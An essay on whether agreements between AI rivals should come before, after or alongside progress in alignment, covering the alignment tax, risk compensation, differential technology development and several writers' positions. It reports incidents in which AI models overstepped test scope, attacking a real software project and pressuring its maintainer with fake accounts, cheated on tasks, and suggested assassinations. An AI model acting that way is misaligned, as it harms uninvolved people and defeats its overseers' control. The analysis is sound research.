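# Should agreements on the use of AI come before, after or alongside progress in alignment?

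## What is being put in order, and why the order might matter

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people running them intend. Other people, in governments, companies and universities, work towards agreements between rivals about who may have the most powerful systems and what they may do with them. The two efforts are happening at the same time, but whether progress in one helps the other may depend on which comes first.

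Suppose two rival developers have each trained an AI system that can, among other things, break into almost any computer network. Neither has deployed its system, because in testing both systems sometimes lied about what they had done and pursued goals nobody had given them, and the developers fear what this behaviour would do at scale. No law or agreement between them prevents deployment, so this fear is the only thing holding them back. Then a university group publishes a method that fixes the problem for a few per cent of the cost of training. Both developers apply it, it works, and within months they are running the systems wherever they can find a use for them. The accidents everyone feared do not happen. But with the fear gone, nothing stops either developer from breaking into the other's networks, selling to any army that will pay, or using a short lead to shut the other out permanently.

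Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) name the problems in this invented case. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, they list four ways in which work on alignment could backfire. One is the "dangerous valley", where a system becomes safe enough that its developer gains by deploying it, while society, which bears part of the risk, still loses. Another is the "bad principal" problem, where a system does just what its owner wants and the owner wants to misuse it. Better alignment eventually solves the first problem, because the accident risk keeps shrinking, but it makes a bad principal more dangerous. The three researchers think people can manage both problems, and they still call alignment efforts "extremely valuable".

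### Obedient AI and good AI

The question of order makes sense only if "alignment" has a narrow meaning. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do. He later called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns only the AI's motive. An assistant who buys you apples because he thinks you like them, when you prefer oranges, is aligned with you but badly informed. Teaching him more about your tastes would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Christiano also separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from that of working out which thing is right. The operator can be anyone, so an AI could be aligned with a hospital or with an extortion gang.

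Developers hope intent alignment will produce controllable AI, which reliably follows its operators' instructions and which they can correct or stop. Such control requires somewhat more than good motives, since a well-meaning assistant can still misread an instruction.

Some older definitions of alignment include a good outcome. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) quotes a 2014 definition by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, in which an aligned system "reliably pursues beneficial goals". On that definition, a system that faithfully helps its owner start a war is not aligned. The question of order then mostly disappears, because anyone who had solved alignment would already have settled what AI is for. Solving intent alignment would still leave that to be settled.

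An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows that a model can be very helpful to its user and still be dangerous to other people. As Guest and colleagues recount, the company first trained the model to be as helpful as possible to users, and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. One tester, using the version without the harmlessness training, posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons for each. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release this version.

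In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses the term "AI control fallacy" for confusing control over an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with being safe from it. If alignment succeeds, he expects several parties to have aligned superintelligence and conflicting intentions, unless one organisation comes to dominate all the rest.

### The alignment tax

Building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one usually involves extra expense, delay or lost performance, known as the alignment tax. The *alignment tax* entry on the forum LessWrong describes an extreme case, "Max Tax", in which aligning a system would destroy all its performance, so a developer would have to choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry credits Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can find the will to accept it, which means holding a system back until it is aligned,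 or researchers can reduce it. An agreement to hold systems back is a way for rivals to accept the tax together, while much technical alignment research is an attempt to reduce it.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, who speak of a safety tax, put it into a formula. In their model of an AI race each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its safety comes out as

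s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, X is the computing power it uses for safety, and p is the performance of its system. A and α describe how well that computing power turns into safety, and θ sets the size of the tax. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds, say from 20 to 1 down to 10 to 1, unless the developer uses more computing power for safety. If α is one half, a value the three researchers use in an illustration, it must use four times as much to get back to 20 to 1. If θ is 0, extra performance takes nothing away from safety. θ can even be negative where only safe products sell, as in the researchers' example of self-driving cars.

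On this description, lowering the tax seems to have only benefits. A developer keeps every option it had before and gives up less by choosing a safe one. A company with a close rival therefore has less reason to cut corners. So it is unsurprising that, as Jensen and colleagues report, people in AI governance are actively looking for ways to reduce the tax.

But that reasoning assumes that nothing else changes. The two developers in the opening case used their extra safety to do what they had been afraid to do. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. The added risk can offset part of the gain in safety, all of it, or more than all of it. A cheap method that would help a careful developer with no rival may leave two careful developers worse off if it lets both enter a contest that neither had dared to start.

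### What rivals could agree on

The agreements at issue come in three kinds, and they do different work.

A use agreement is a commitment between rivals on what they will not do with powerful AI, such as attacking one another. For a plain example from outside AI, take the 1995 United Nations protocol on blinding lasers, which Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts among the more successful bans. Lasers stayed legal; the parties gave up weapons aimed at blinding people, and did so before anyone had used one in battle. (Weapons that dazzle have appeared since, and may partly get round it.)

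Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors obtain the most capable AI or the means to build it. The model is nuclear controls. Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the general secrets of the bomb, but they could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. The closest equivalents in AI are large clusters of computer chips and the weights of a trained model, which are a file of numbers that a thief could copy and run.

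Power-sharing arrangements give several parties a say over powerful AI or a share of its benefits, so that no one party holds all the power. A developer might promise in advance to share what it earns from very powerful systems. Guest and colleagues mention such promises as one way to make others feel less need to rush.

In the opening case, a use agreement would have let both developers deploy while keeping them off each other's networks. Nonproliferation would not have restrained either developer, since both already had the system, though it might have kept out a third. Power-sharing would have reduced the pressure to win by making a loss less catastrophic. Actual bargains may combine these kinds of agreement. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work, inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on a deal in which the leader in a race shares some technology and the laggard drops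 out in return.

All of these depend on verification, which means each party checking that the others keep the agreement. They also differ from capability restraint, which means deliberately developing or deploying AI more slowly, or to a lower level, than is possible. Rivals can agree on restraint, but a developer can also practise it alone, as the two in the example did for as long as they were frightened.

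### Choosing the order in which things arrive

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea of steering the order of inventions "differential technological development". He argued that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably never be fully effective, and that with some technologies, such as nanomachines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore thought they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, that meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

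Bostrom conjectures that people will obtain every important capability that is possible, so long as science and technology do not stop. Sandberg argues that even if this is true, the order in which capabilities arrive affects how much damage happens along the way. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, he writes, there would have been no massive pandemics in the New World.

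This is a good point about timing, but it takes for granted that the sailors would have vaccinated the people they met. Nielsen observes in his 2024 notes that a group can turn a vaccine into something close to a weapon by denying it to others. An earlier vaccine would have made it possible to save the Americas, but whether that happened would have depended on whoever owned the vaccine.

Sandberg was also one of five co-authors who took the idea to a wider policy audience in *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). They suggested delaying technologies that add to a risk and speeding up those that reduce it, which they sorted into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology alters the dangerous thing itself, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without changing the source.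 A substitute technology replaces the source, as solar power can replace coal. The claims became more modest in revision. The early working paper offered a "principle" of reducing risk by changing the "relative timing" of technologies. By the end of 2023 the co-authors were presenting the idea as one lens among others and not as a replacement for broader governance, and the journal version was retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

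In the forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the team saw merit in broadening "technology" to include "institution design principles". An agreement between rivals is an institution, so if institutions belong in the sequence, it makes sense to ask whether a particular agreement should come before a particular technology.

### Whether alignment counts as protective

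Alignment seems to be a clear example of a safety technology, since it alters the dangerous thing itself. Sandberg finds the application to AI "very clear", because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a method of ensuring its safety. Nielsen's 2024 notes also call successful alignment work an example of the idea, but a footnote adds a concern. AI companies often argue that they must build better systems in order to learn how to align them, and Nielsen thinks this is likely to be "strongly destabilizing". Nielsen's 2025 essay raises the worry in its main text, saying that people who work on alignment reduce certain risks but also make superintelligence much easier to develop commercially.

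The two effects are hard to separate because they often come from the same technique. Guest and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers have used it to make models better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. An AI that does what its developer intends is more useful to that developer.

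One of Nielsen's military examples of this problem is the shield against long-range missiles that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. Many analysts argued that a country with such a shield would be more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation, even though a shield seems defensive because it only stops missiles. Nobody could settle that dispute by inspecting the shield, because the answer depended on what its owner would do once it felt safe. The same is true of the cheap method in the opening case.

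There have been attempts to repair differential technological development. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. This advice is sensible but limited, and they admit that reviewers sometimes disagreed with their examples of such work. Sandberg argues that reordering technologies is more likely to succeed when the protective technology mainly has direct effects, and less likely when the effects run through several steps or the technology is general-purpose. Alignment fits these conditions awkwardly, because its direct effect is protective but the worrying effects come a step later, through what people do with a general-purpose system they have come to trust. We would therefore already have to know how people will behave once AI is aligned before we could use differential technological development to decide whether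 alignment should wait for agreements.

### Four answers

On one view, rivals should reach agreements before controllable AI exists, while distrust of the machines still gives them a shared reason to hold back. On another, researchers should press on with alignment without waiting for agreements, since promises about the use of AI achieve little if nobody can control it. On a third view, the two should advance in steps, with progress on each a condition for the next step on the other. Some people doubt that anyone can impose an order on so many companies, governments and researchers.

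Much of the disagreement is about facts, or at least predictions. One question is whether a developer with a safer system would take on enough extra risk to cancel the gain, and whether its rivals would speed up in response. Another is whether rivals that can each trust their own AI would still fear one another enough to bargain, or whether the one ahead would lose interest. A third is whether rivals could reach an agreement early, before they know what the systems will be able to do or how to check on one another. Here Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

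## The case for agreements before controllable AI

The simplest reason to seek agreements early is that developers give up little by promising not to use AI in certain ways while they are still afraid to deploy it. In the opening case, either developer could have promised not to break into the other's networks and lost almost nothing, since neither dared to deploy its system anyway. Once the fix worked, the same promise would have meant giving up a real advantage. Nielsen's 2025 essay gives a deeper reason, based on his distinction between controlling AI and being safe from it.

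Nielsen, a physicist with a long history in AI, recalls in the talk *Which Future?* (2026) that he took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and then declined any further involvement. On 27 November 2026 he took down his free textbook on neural networks (Winer, *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years*, 2026). In the notice he put in its place, which the blogger nescio13 partly reprints in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026), Nielsen writes that the leading AI companies are endangering everyone and that he does not want to train people for their work, even in a very small way.

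### Four premises

The essay and the postscript he added in June 2025 cover a lot of ground, but the argument about alignment has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever or whatever wields that power.
2. Alignment is a kind of safety that the market already pays for.
3. Work on alignment brings superintelligent AI closer.
4. The market does not pay for the kinds of safety that would contain the power itself, so they stay scarce.

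Nielsen concludes that alignment is a subsidiary goal, and that someone who wants to lower the risk should usually work on something else.

To show what he means by power, Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus and help release it. Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill millions, by one historian's account, and failed mainly because its attacks were clumsy. AI could give such a group the competence it lacked. Nielsen doubts that anyone can separate dangerous knowledge from the knowledge everybody wants. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.

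In his 2026 talk, Nielsen argues that the market pays for safety when customers quickly see and suffer the harm of going without it. Airlines are an example, with deaths per passenger down roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Companies supply safety badly when the harm takes decades to show, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. Nielsen puts most alignment work in the same class as airline safety, because a chatbot that insults people or ignores instructions loses customers.

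Airlines are an awkward example because, as nescio13 objects, much of their "market" safety comes from legal and political institutions, which certify aircraft, investigate crashes and make the people who could have prevented a harm pay for it. A bigger problem is that Nielsen's own criteria seem to put part of alignment among the problems that markets neglect. If a company lost control of a superintelligent system, the harm would fall on everybody, and customers might see no warning beforehand. Companies have strong reasons to fix misbehaviour that customers notice, but less reason to fix a failure that would happen only once. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The first disputed claim listed in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is "AI safety will not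 be solved on its own". Companies could therefore spend heavily on alignment and still neglect the part that matters most.

Nielsen's main evidence that alignment work speeds up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed as a product and so helped start the present race. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* supports this claim by arguing that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable. Neither source measures the speed-up, and the strength of the whole argument depends on how large it is.

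The protections that companies do not sell are what Nielsen now calls external alignment, meaning changes to the world outside an AI system that make it safe to have the system around. His model is fire. We do not try to make matches that refuse to burn houses down. We rely on building codes, fire-resistant materials and alarms, which cost the United States about $273 billion in 2014, while fires caused $55 billion in losses. These defences took millennia to develop. In his November notice Nielsen asks readers to imagine that all the technological problems of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the ozone hole, had arrived in 1901, with an equally hard set in 1902 and another in 1903. He thinks the world would eventually have been liable to collapse. (nescio13 is a little less gloomy, noting that countries did handle several of these problems at once, partly because a few superpowers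 could tell the rest what to do.)

Because of this difference in speed, the complaint about priorities is also an argument about order. If institutions take decades to build and aligned AI takes years, people have to start on the institutions well before alignment succeeds.

### A test for choosing work

Nielsen suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies "more central and powerful" or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. Given what everyone else is already doing, he thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always better. By this standard, work on a public system for catching dangerous orders of synthetic DNA would be preferable to work on a better way of training a company's next model.

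He admits his advice has weaknesses. Asked what people should do instead of working on alignment, he answers "I wish I knew". He sees many useful small steps but no complete path to safety. People who work on defences will also need more and more AI, so they will end up strengthening the companies they hoped to counterbalance.

The test runs into another difficulty when we apply it to use agreements. An agreement between two governments would not restrain the cult, which will not sign one. The danger Nielsen stresses calls for nonproliferation, but nonproliferation centralises control of the technology among the few who keep it. He leans, with low confidence, towards counting open-source AI as decentralising. Yet he also quotes a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which concluded that releasing the weights of future models would spread the ability to make pandemic agents, however well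 developers had safeguarded the models. The technologist Ramez Naam is more consistent. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentration of power the greatest risk and wants AI capabilities spread widely, but that means giving up on keeping them from the cult.

So the test gives no clear result for a treaty that, for example, confined superintelligence to two closely monitored projects. Power-sharing that gave countries without such a project a real say over the two might ease the conflict. Someone would still have to monitor the projects, which also worries Nielsen. He wants technology to enforce the limits on surveillance, so that nobody has to trust the officials in charge, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to build such a system.

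### Nay on getting the order wrong

John Nay, who works on law and AI, addressed the question of order more directly in 2022. He distinguished intent alignment from what he called societal alignment, in which AI systems take their values from human-run democratic processes and humans have the final say in disputes. He thought solving intent alignment would not lower the risk of catastrophe enough and might even raise it.

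He starts from the fact that people want incompatible things. If several of them own AI that faithfully pursues their separate aims, their conflicts could grow beyond anyone's control. Obedient AI would also give its owners a large and growing advantage over everyone else. They would then have good reason to obstruct any proposal to replace it with AI that answers to society as a whole, because they would lose power. If AI that answers to society came first, it would already be powerful and could help limit the spread of AI that answers only to its owner, or the damage it does.

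Nay put the central comparison as an inequality:

P(catastrophe | intent-aligned AI) ≫ P(catastrophe | societally aligned AI)

Here P stands for probability, the bar for "given", and the double sign for "much greater than". The inequality is plausible, but it does not show that intent alignment raises the total risk. To show that, we would have to compare a world with intent-aligned AI to the world we would otherwise get. If developers would otherwise have deployed unaligned systems, intent alignment could be a large improvement. It makes things worse only if developers would have held back without it, or if it draws effort away from something better, as Nay also believed.

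The part about owners resisting seems strongest to me because it assumes only that they dislike giving up power, and nothing about how fast AI develops. An optimist might reply that a thoughtful, public-spirited team could build obedient AI first and use it to work out what society should want. That may be true, but the outcome would then depend on who wins. Another reply is that our wishes normally carry an unspoken condition that the AI should not wreck the social order. That is true when someone wants groceries delivered, but not when they want a coup.

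Nay's diagnosis fits rival states better than his remedy does. He was impressed by US democratic institutions, but they cannot settle a dispute between the United States and China, because China is not a party to them. Between states, some negotiated agreement would have to take the place of democratic deliberation.

Later writers share this worry but propose different remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list AI takeover as one of ten challenges, alongside destructive technologies and concentrations of power, and ask which of these challenges people can safely leave to an aligned superintelligence. They single out challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early, and Nay's point about owners is an example of such an opportunity. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), the researcher David Dalrymple,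 known as davidad, argues that global coordination around the safe use of AI is no longer plausible. He instead puts his hopes in AI systems that recognise shared ideas of the good and form coalitions to defend them. Like Nay, he wants AI to serve something better than its owner's wishes, but he expects to find it in the AI's own understanding rather than in a democratic procedure.

### Two claims that sound alike

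People often conflate a moderate and a strong version of the case. The moderate claim is that governance should get more of the next person's time or the next donation than alignment does. The strong claim is that alignment work does harm until governance exists. Someone can accept the moderate claim and still welcome every advance in alignment.

Otto Barten (2023) makes the moderate claim in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, reasoning that one safe AI does not protect us if somebody else can build an unsafe one. Some researchers hoped that the first aligned AI would perform a "pivotal act", such as destroying the chips that any rival would need, but no leading company seems to be planning this. Regulation therefore has to keep unsafe developers away from advanced AI whether or not anybody solves alignment. If it can do that, it can also stop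 everyone, including the leading companies. Barten accepts that alignment could bring great benefits, but he would leave it to industry, which would also have to prove that the results are safe.

One reader replied to Barten that a regime able to prevent unauthorised AI forever would need more stability and surveillance than any state has had, and could lock in a society that few of us would choose. Barten thought this too gloomy, arguing that although some firms and researchers would lose some freedom, most people would hardly notice. That may be true while the most capable AI needs huge clusters of chips, but it would be much harder to believe if a laptop were enough.

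Nielsen firmly holds the moderate claim, as his test for choosing work shows, and he comes close to the strong one. In the postscript he writes that he fears many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. But in a note to the postscript he says that much alignment work may damage the prospects for safe superintelligence "unless the other work that is needed is also going on". He is therefore asking for the two efforts to proceed together, not for alignment researchers to stop until a treaty is signed.

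Nay came closer to saying that agreements must come first. He argued that, if his arguments were right, research that makes AI more capable while moving us closer to intent alignment does more harm than good, and he thought most current alignment research did both.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call for a similarly aggressive policy response, but for a different reason. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to pursue the wrong goals and kill everyone. A reliable alignment method would remove much of their reason for alarm, but if nothing else changed, it would give Nielsen more, because more people could then use the power of such systems.

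The strong claim needs much more evidence than the moderate one. The moderate claim requires only that an extra researcher adds less to alignment than to governance, while the strong one requires that the harm from bringing AI closer outweighs the harm from the accidents that alignment prevents. Nielsen seems unsure of this balance. His colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if we are heading for a singleton, a single AI or organisation that dominates the world, then alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that the focus on alignment has probably brought a singleton closer in time while making one less likely, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated". I think he is right, and his answer is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment work has been harmful on the whole.

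### If there is no cheap way to end the world

Nielsen uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. He thinks it likely that such recipes exist and that superintelligent AI would find them. In a reply to Nielsen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Sharmake agreed that alignment is no longer the top priority but still considered it a net benefit. He doubted that recipes for ruin exist outside biotechnology and perhaps nanotechnology. He argued that once people have spread through space, the distances would let them isolate any disaster, so we could leave the question to aligned superintelligence.

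Biotechnology is a large exception, since it is Nielsen's main example. Sharmake also expects the great structures in space to be built within a hundred years of aligned superintelligence, so everyone could spend most of a century on one planet with whatever the AI has discovered.

Even if Sharmake is right and biology turns out to be defensible too, part of Nielsen's argument would still stand. By 2026 he had come to describe the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree, which changes with technology and institutions, rather than as true or false. His scenario of a century's problems arriving in one year requires only that dangers emerge faster than people can organise against them, not that any single recipe for catastrophe exists. Nay's argument does not depend on cheap weapons either, since it holds for two states with obedient AI and expensive weapons.

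The agreement we would need depends on who could end the world. If anyone with a modest budget could do it, nonproliferation would have to be almost perfect, because a single breach might be fatal. If only a few large powers could, a use agreement among them would cover most of the danger, and they could survive some violations. The second problem is hard, but governments have at least lived with something like it since they acquired nuclear weapons.

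### Whether aligned AI could refuse

An obvious answer is to align AI with a principle such as "do not develop technologies that our institutions cannot handle". A superintelligence should be good at predicting which technologies those are. People have sometimes followed such a principle themselves. For example, biologists have publicly abandoned work on mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise.

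Nielsen thinks such refusals would not last, because armies will not accept an AI that withholds military knowledge and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. Esvelt's group did something close to this for a few hundred dollars, making an openly available language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. In his 2026 talk, Nielsen adds the case of Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute. Its makers left viruses that infect animals, plants and their relatives out of the training data, and the model then did very badly when prompted for viruses that infect humans. But they released the model openly and warned that further training might undo the precaution. Researchers developing gene therapies have a good commercial reason to undo it.

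These examples concern models that anyone can download. Refusal could work for a company that keeps its weights secret, but only while something else stops others from stealing the weights or building an equivalent that doesn't refuse. An AI that refuses its operator on principle also goes beyond intent alignment, because it is no longer simply doing what the operator wants. Somebody has to choose the principle and get every serious developer to adopt it, which among rivals amounts to an agreement.

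Aligned AI might instead defend us against whatever others build. Chris Leong, another reader who responded to Nielsen's essay, argued that institutions and defensive technologies only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence could provide a stable solution. Nielsen in effect answered this in a 2026 talk, saying that no such final solution exists and that every society, including one made up of machines, will have to worry about the next, more powerful newcomer.

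A reply to Barten describes how a civilisation rich in aligned AI could stop engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation, and could find the flaws in its software before a poorer attacker did. If physics allowed some ruinous device, the larger civilisation would probably discover it first and could enforce a ban. Barten answered that such an expansion of machine power would frighten the public, who would rein it in, and that an AI strong enough to seize control might still be too weak to build all these defences.

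I find the defensive case more persuasive than Barten does, at least against small groups, but it is much less reassuring about states. A later reply in the same exchange concedes that such rapid growth could let one country safely disarm its rivals, which would end nuclear deterrence. The rivals would see this coming and, according to the reply, could either make a deal to hold back or expand as fast as possible. So even on this hopeful view of aligned AI, somebody has to negotiate with a rival before the expansion begins.

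## The case for pursuing alignment without waiting for agreements

Someone can accept that obedient AI would be dangerous in the hands of rival states and still think it would be a mistake to delay alignment work until those states agree. People who hold this view don't usually dismiss agreements, but they argue that promises about AI mean little while nobody can control it, that developers are not holding back anyway, that safety research gives negotiators evidence to agree on, and that a delay would help whoever ignored it. One of these arguments can be wrong without undermining the others, and two of them are hard to combine.

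### Promises about systems that nobody controls

Even if two states sincerely promise not to attack each other's computer networks, an AI system run by one of them could attack the other's networks without being instructed to.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has already had this experience on a small scale, which it describes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). In July 2026 the institute found that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. It had asked one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody came to harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting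 incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models were off.

Nobody at the institute wanted an attack. But if the institute had been a military agency and the maintainer had worked for a rival state, the rival would have had to decide whether to believe the attack was unintended. A victim cannot easily tell an accident from a deliberate breach, and a state that did order an attack could blame its AI. Uncontrolled systems therefore make an agreement harder to verify as well as to keep.

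Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a rule for autonomous weapons that also depends on being able to control them. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants democracies to require such weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. Both methods work only if the weapon stops when someone with that authority orders it to.

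This argument holds for use agreements but not for every kind of agreement. A government can promise not to buy certain chips, or not to train a system above a certain size, without knowing how to control the resulting system. The argument also doesn't show that a use agreement has to wait for progress in alignment. Rivals could sign while they are still afraid and count on later alignment work to enable them to keep the promise.

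### Alignment in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best of these scores are good, but a low rate on ordinary tasks may not carry over to unusual ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the institute's scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results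 in other companies' models.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of the company's models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may catch less. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, thought most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 forum post, gives one reason for such worry. Even optimists about monitoring and control expect those methods to fail once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour when it is shown to them,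 and nobody knows when that will be. People who hold this view think alignment research is already behind, and that stopping it during negotiations would put it further behind.

### A restraint that may not exist

In the opening case, cheap alignment removed the fear that held the two developers back. If developers are already going as fast as they can, there is no such fear to remove, and better alignment simply makes the systems they deploy safer. (A later section gives the formal condition for this.)

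Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises with its protective filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released the model despite this known alignment failure, with filters designed to block such activity.

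The filters are a mild form of restraint, though, and a company that fully trusted its model might drop them. The argument also applies mainly to the present. Developers may become more cautious when a system could do enormous good but also enormous damage if it failed. Alignment methods that researchers discover now will still exist then, and could weaken that caution when it matters. Relying on this argument therefore means expecting developers to keep ignoring the danger as it grows.

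Some people who want the United States to beat China argue that society will never let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The lack of convincing alignment methods could then become the main obstacle to deployment, so a company that wants to win should spend much more on them. This argument may persuade people who care only about winning. But if it is right, public fear restrains developers, and alignment work removes that restraint. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore can't also claim that alignment work is harmless because nothing restrains developers anyway.

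### Evidence that rivals could share

Suppose three developers put the chance that a new system causes a disaster at 1%, 10% and 30%. The first is likely to deploy, and the other two may feel they have to follow. Research that brought the three estimates closer together would make an agreement easier even if it didn't make the system safer.

Amodei makes a version of this argument in an essay on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He writes that because people cannot see how models work, it is hard to find definitive evidence of large risks such as deception, and so hard to rally support for dealing with them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* says the team's mission is to "accelerate coordination around AI safety by producing evidence of emerging risks". *Returning to ARC* also suggests that better detection of misalignment could "provide the foundation for regulation".

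Evidence also helps people write better rules. In his 2026 essay, Amodei recalls thinking in 2023 and 2024 that binding laws were premature, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. He says Anthropic's own voluntary rules had taught him that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, those that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. He now thinks the evidence justifies mandatory testing by outside parties and giving the government power to block a release.

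His main example of what changed is Claude Mythos Preview, which showed how much damage advanced models could do to computer security. But that was a discovery about the model's capabilities, and it would have been alarming even if the model obeyed every instruction. Rivals could get much of the evidence they need by testing capabilities, without waiting for progress in alignment.

The argument also covers only some alignment research. Tests and interpretability produce evidence, but a training method that stops a model from lying produces little, and may remove some, since a model that visibly misbehaves is a persuasive warning. Even good evidence can be disputed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. A government that wanted to dismiss the incident could say the model thought it was harming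 nobody. The researchers recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, but rivals would have to accept that standard before the evidence could help them reach an agreement.

### Who would gain from a delay

If the most careful developers stopped working on alignment, the least careful would not take over the work. They would keep building, and the most powerful systems might come from them. The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* applies similar reasoning to pauses in AI development. It objects that many proposals, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, would restrict private companies but would not cover government programmes. Such a pause would shift capability to organisations with less oversight, and a misaligned military system is no safer than a misaligned commercial one.

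Gray Swan's results show that some models behave far better than others, but they are a poor guide to which companies are careful, and so to how much depends on who leads. InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, while open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But Google had models at 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%, which covers most of the range.

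This argument also has a gap, because delaying alignment makes careful developers lose their lead only if they refuse to deploy without it. If they would deploy anyway, they keep their lead but run a greater risk. So the argument works only if developers hold back, contrary to the earlier one. Both can be right if some developers hold back and others do not, which is quite plausible. Better alignment would then let the careful developers compete again, which is good if they overtake the careless ones but less good if the careless ones speed up in response.

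### Getting control first and bargaining afterwards

Amodei set out a more ambitious plan in a 2024 essay, which he and the RAND Corporation call the entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead, which may be temporary, to build military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same terms. Amodei thought this could at best lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead.

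In this plan, the coalition makes an agreement with its rivals last, and mostly on its own terms. The plan depends on the coalition controlling its own AI, because a lead in systems that nobody controls gives it no bargaining power.

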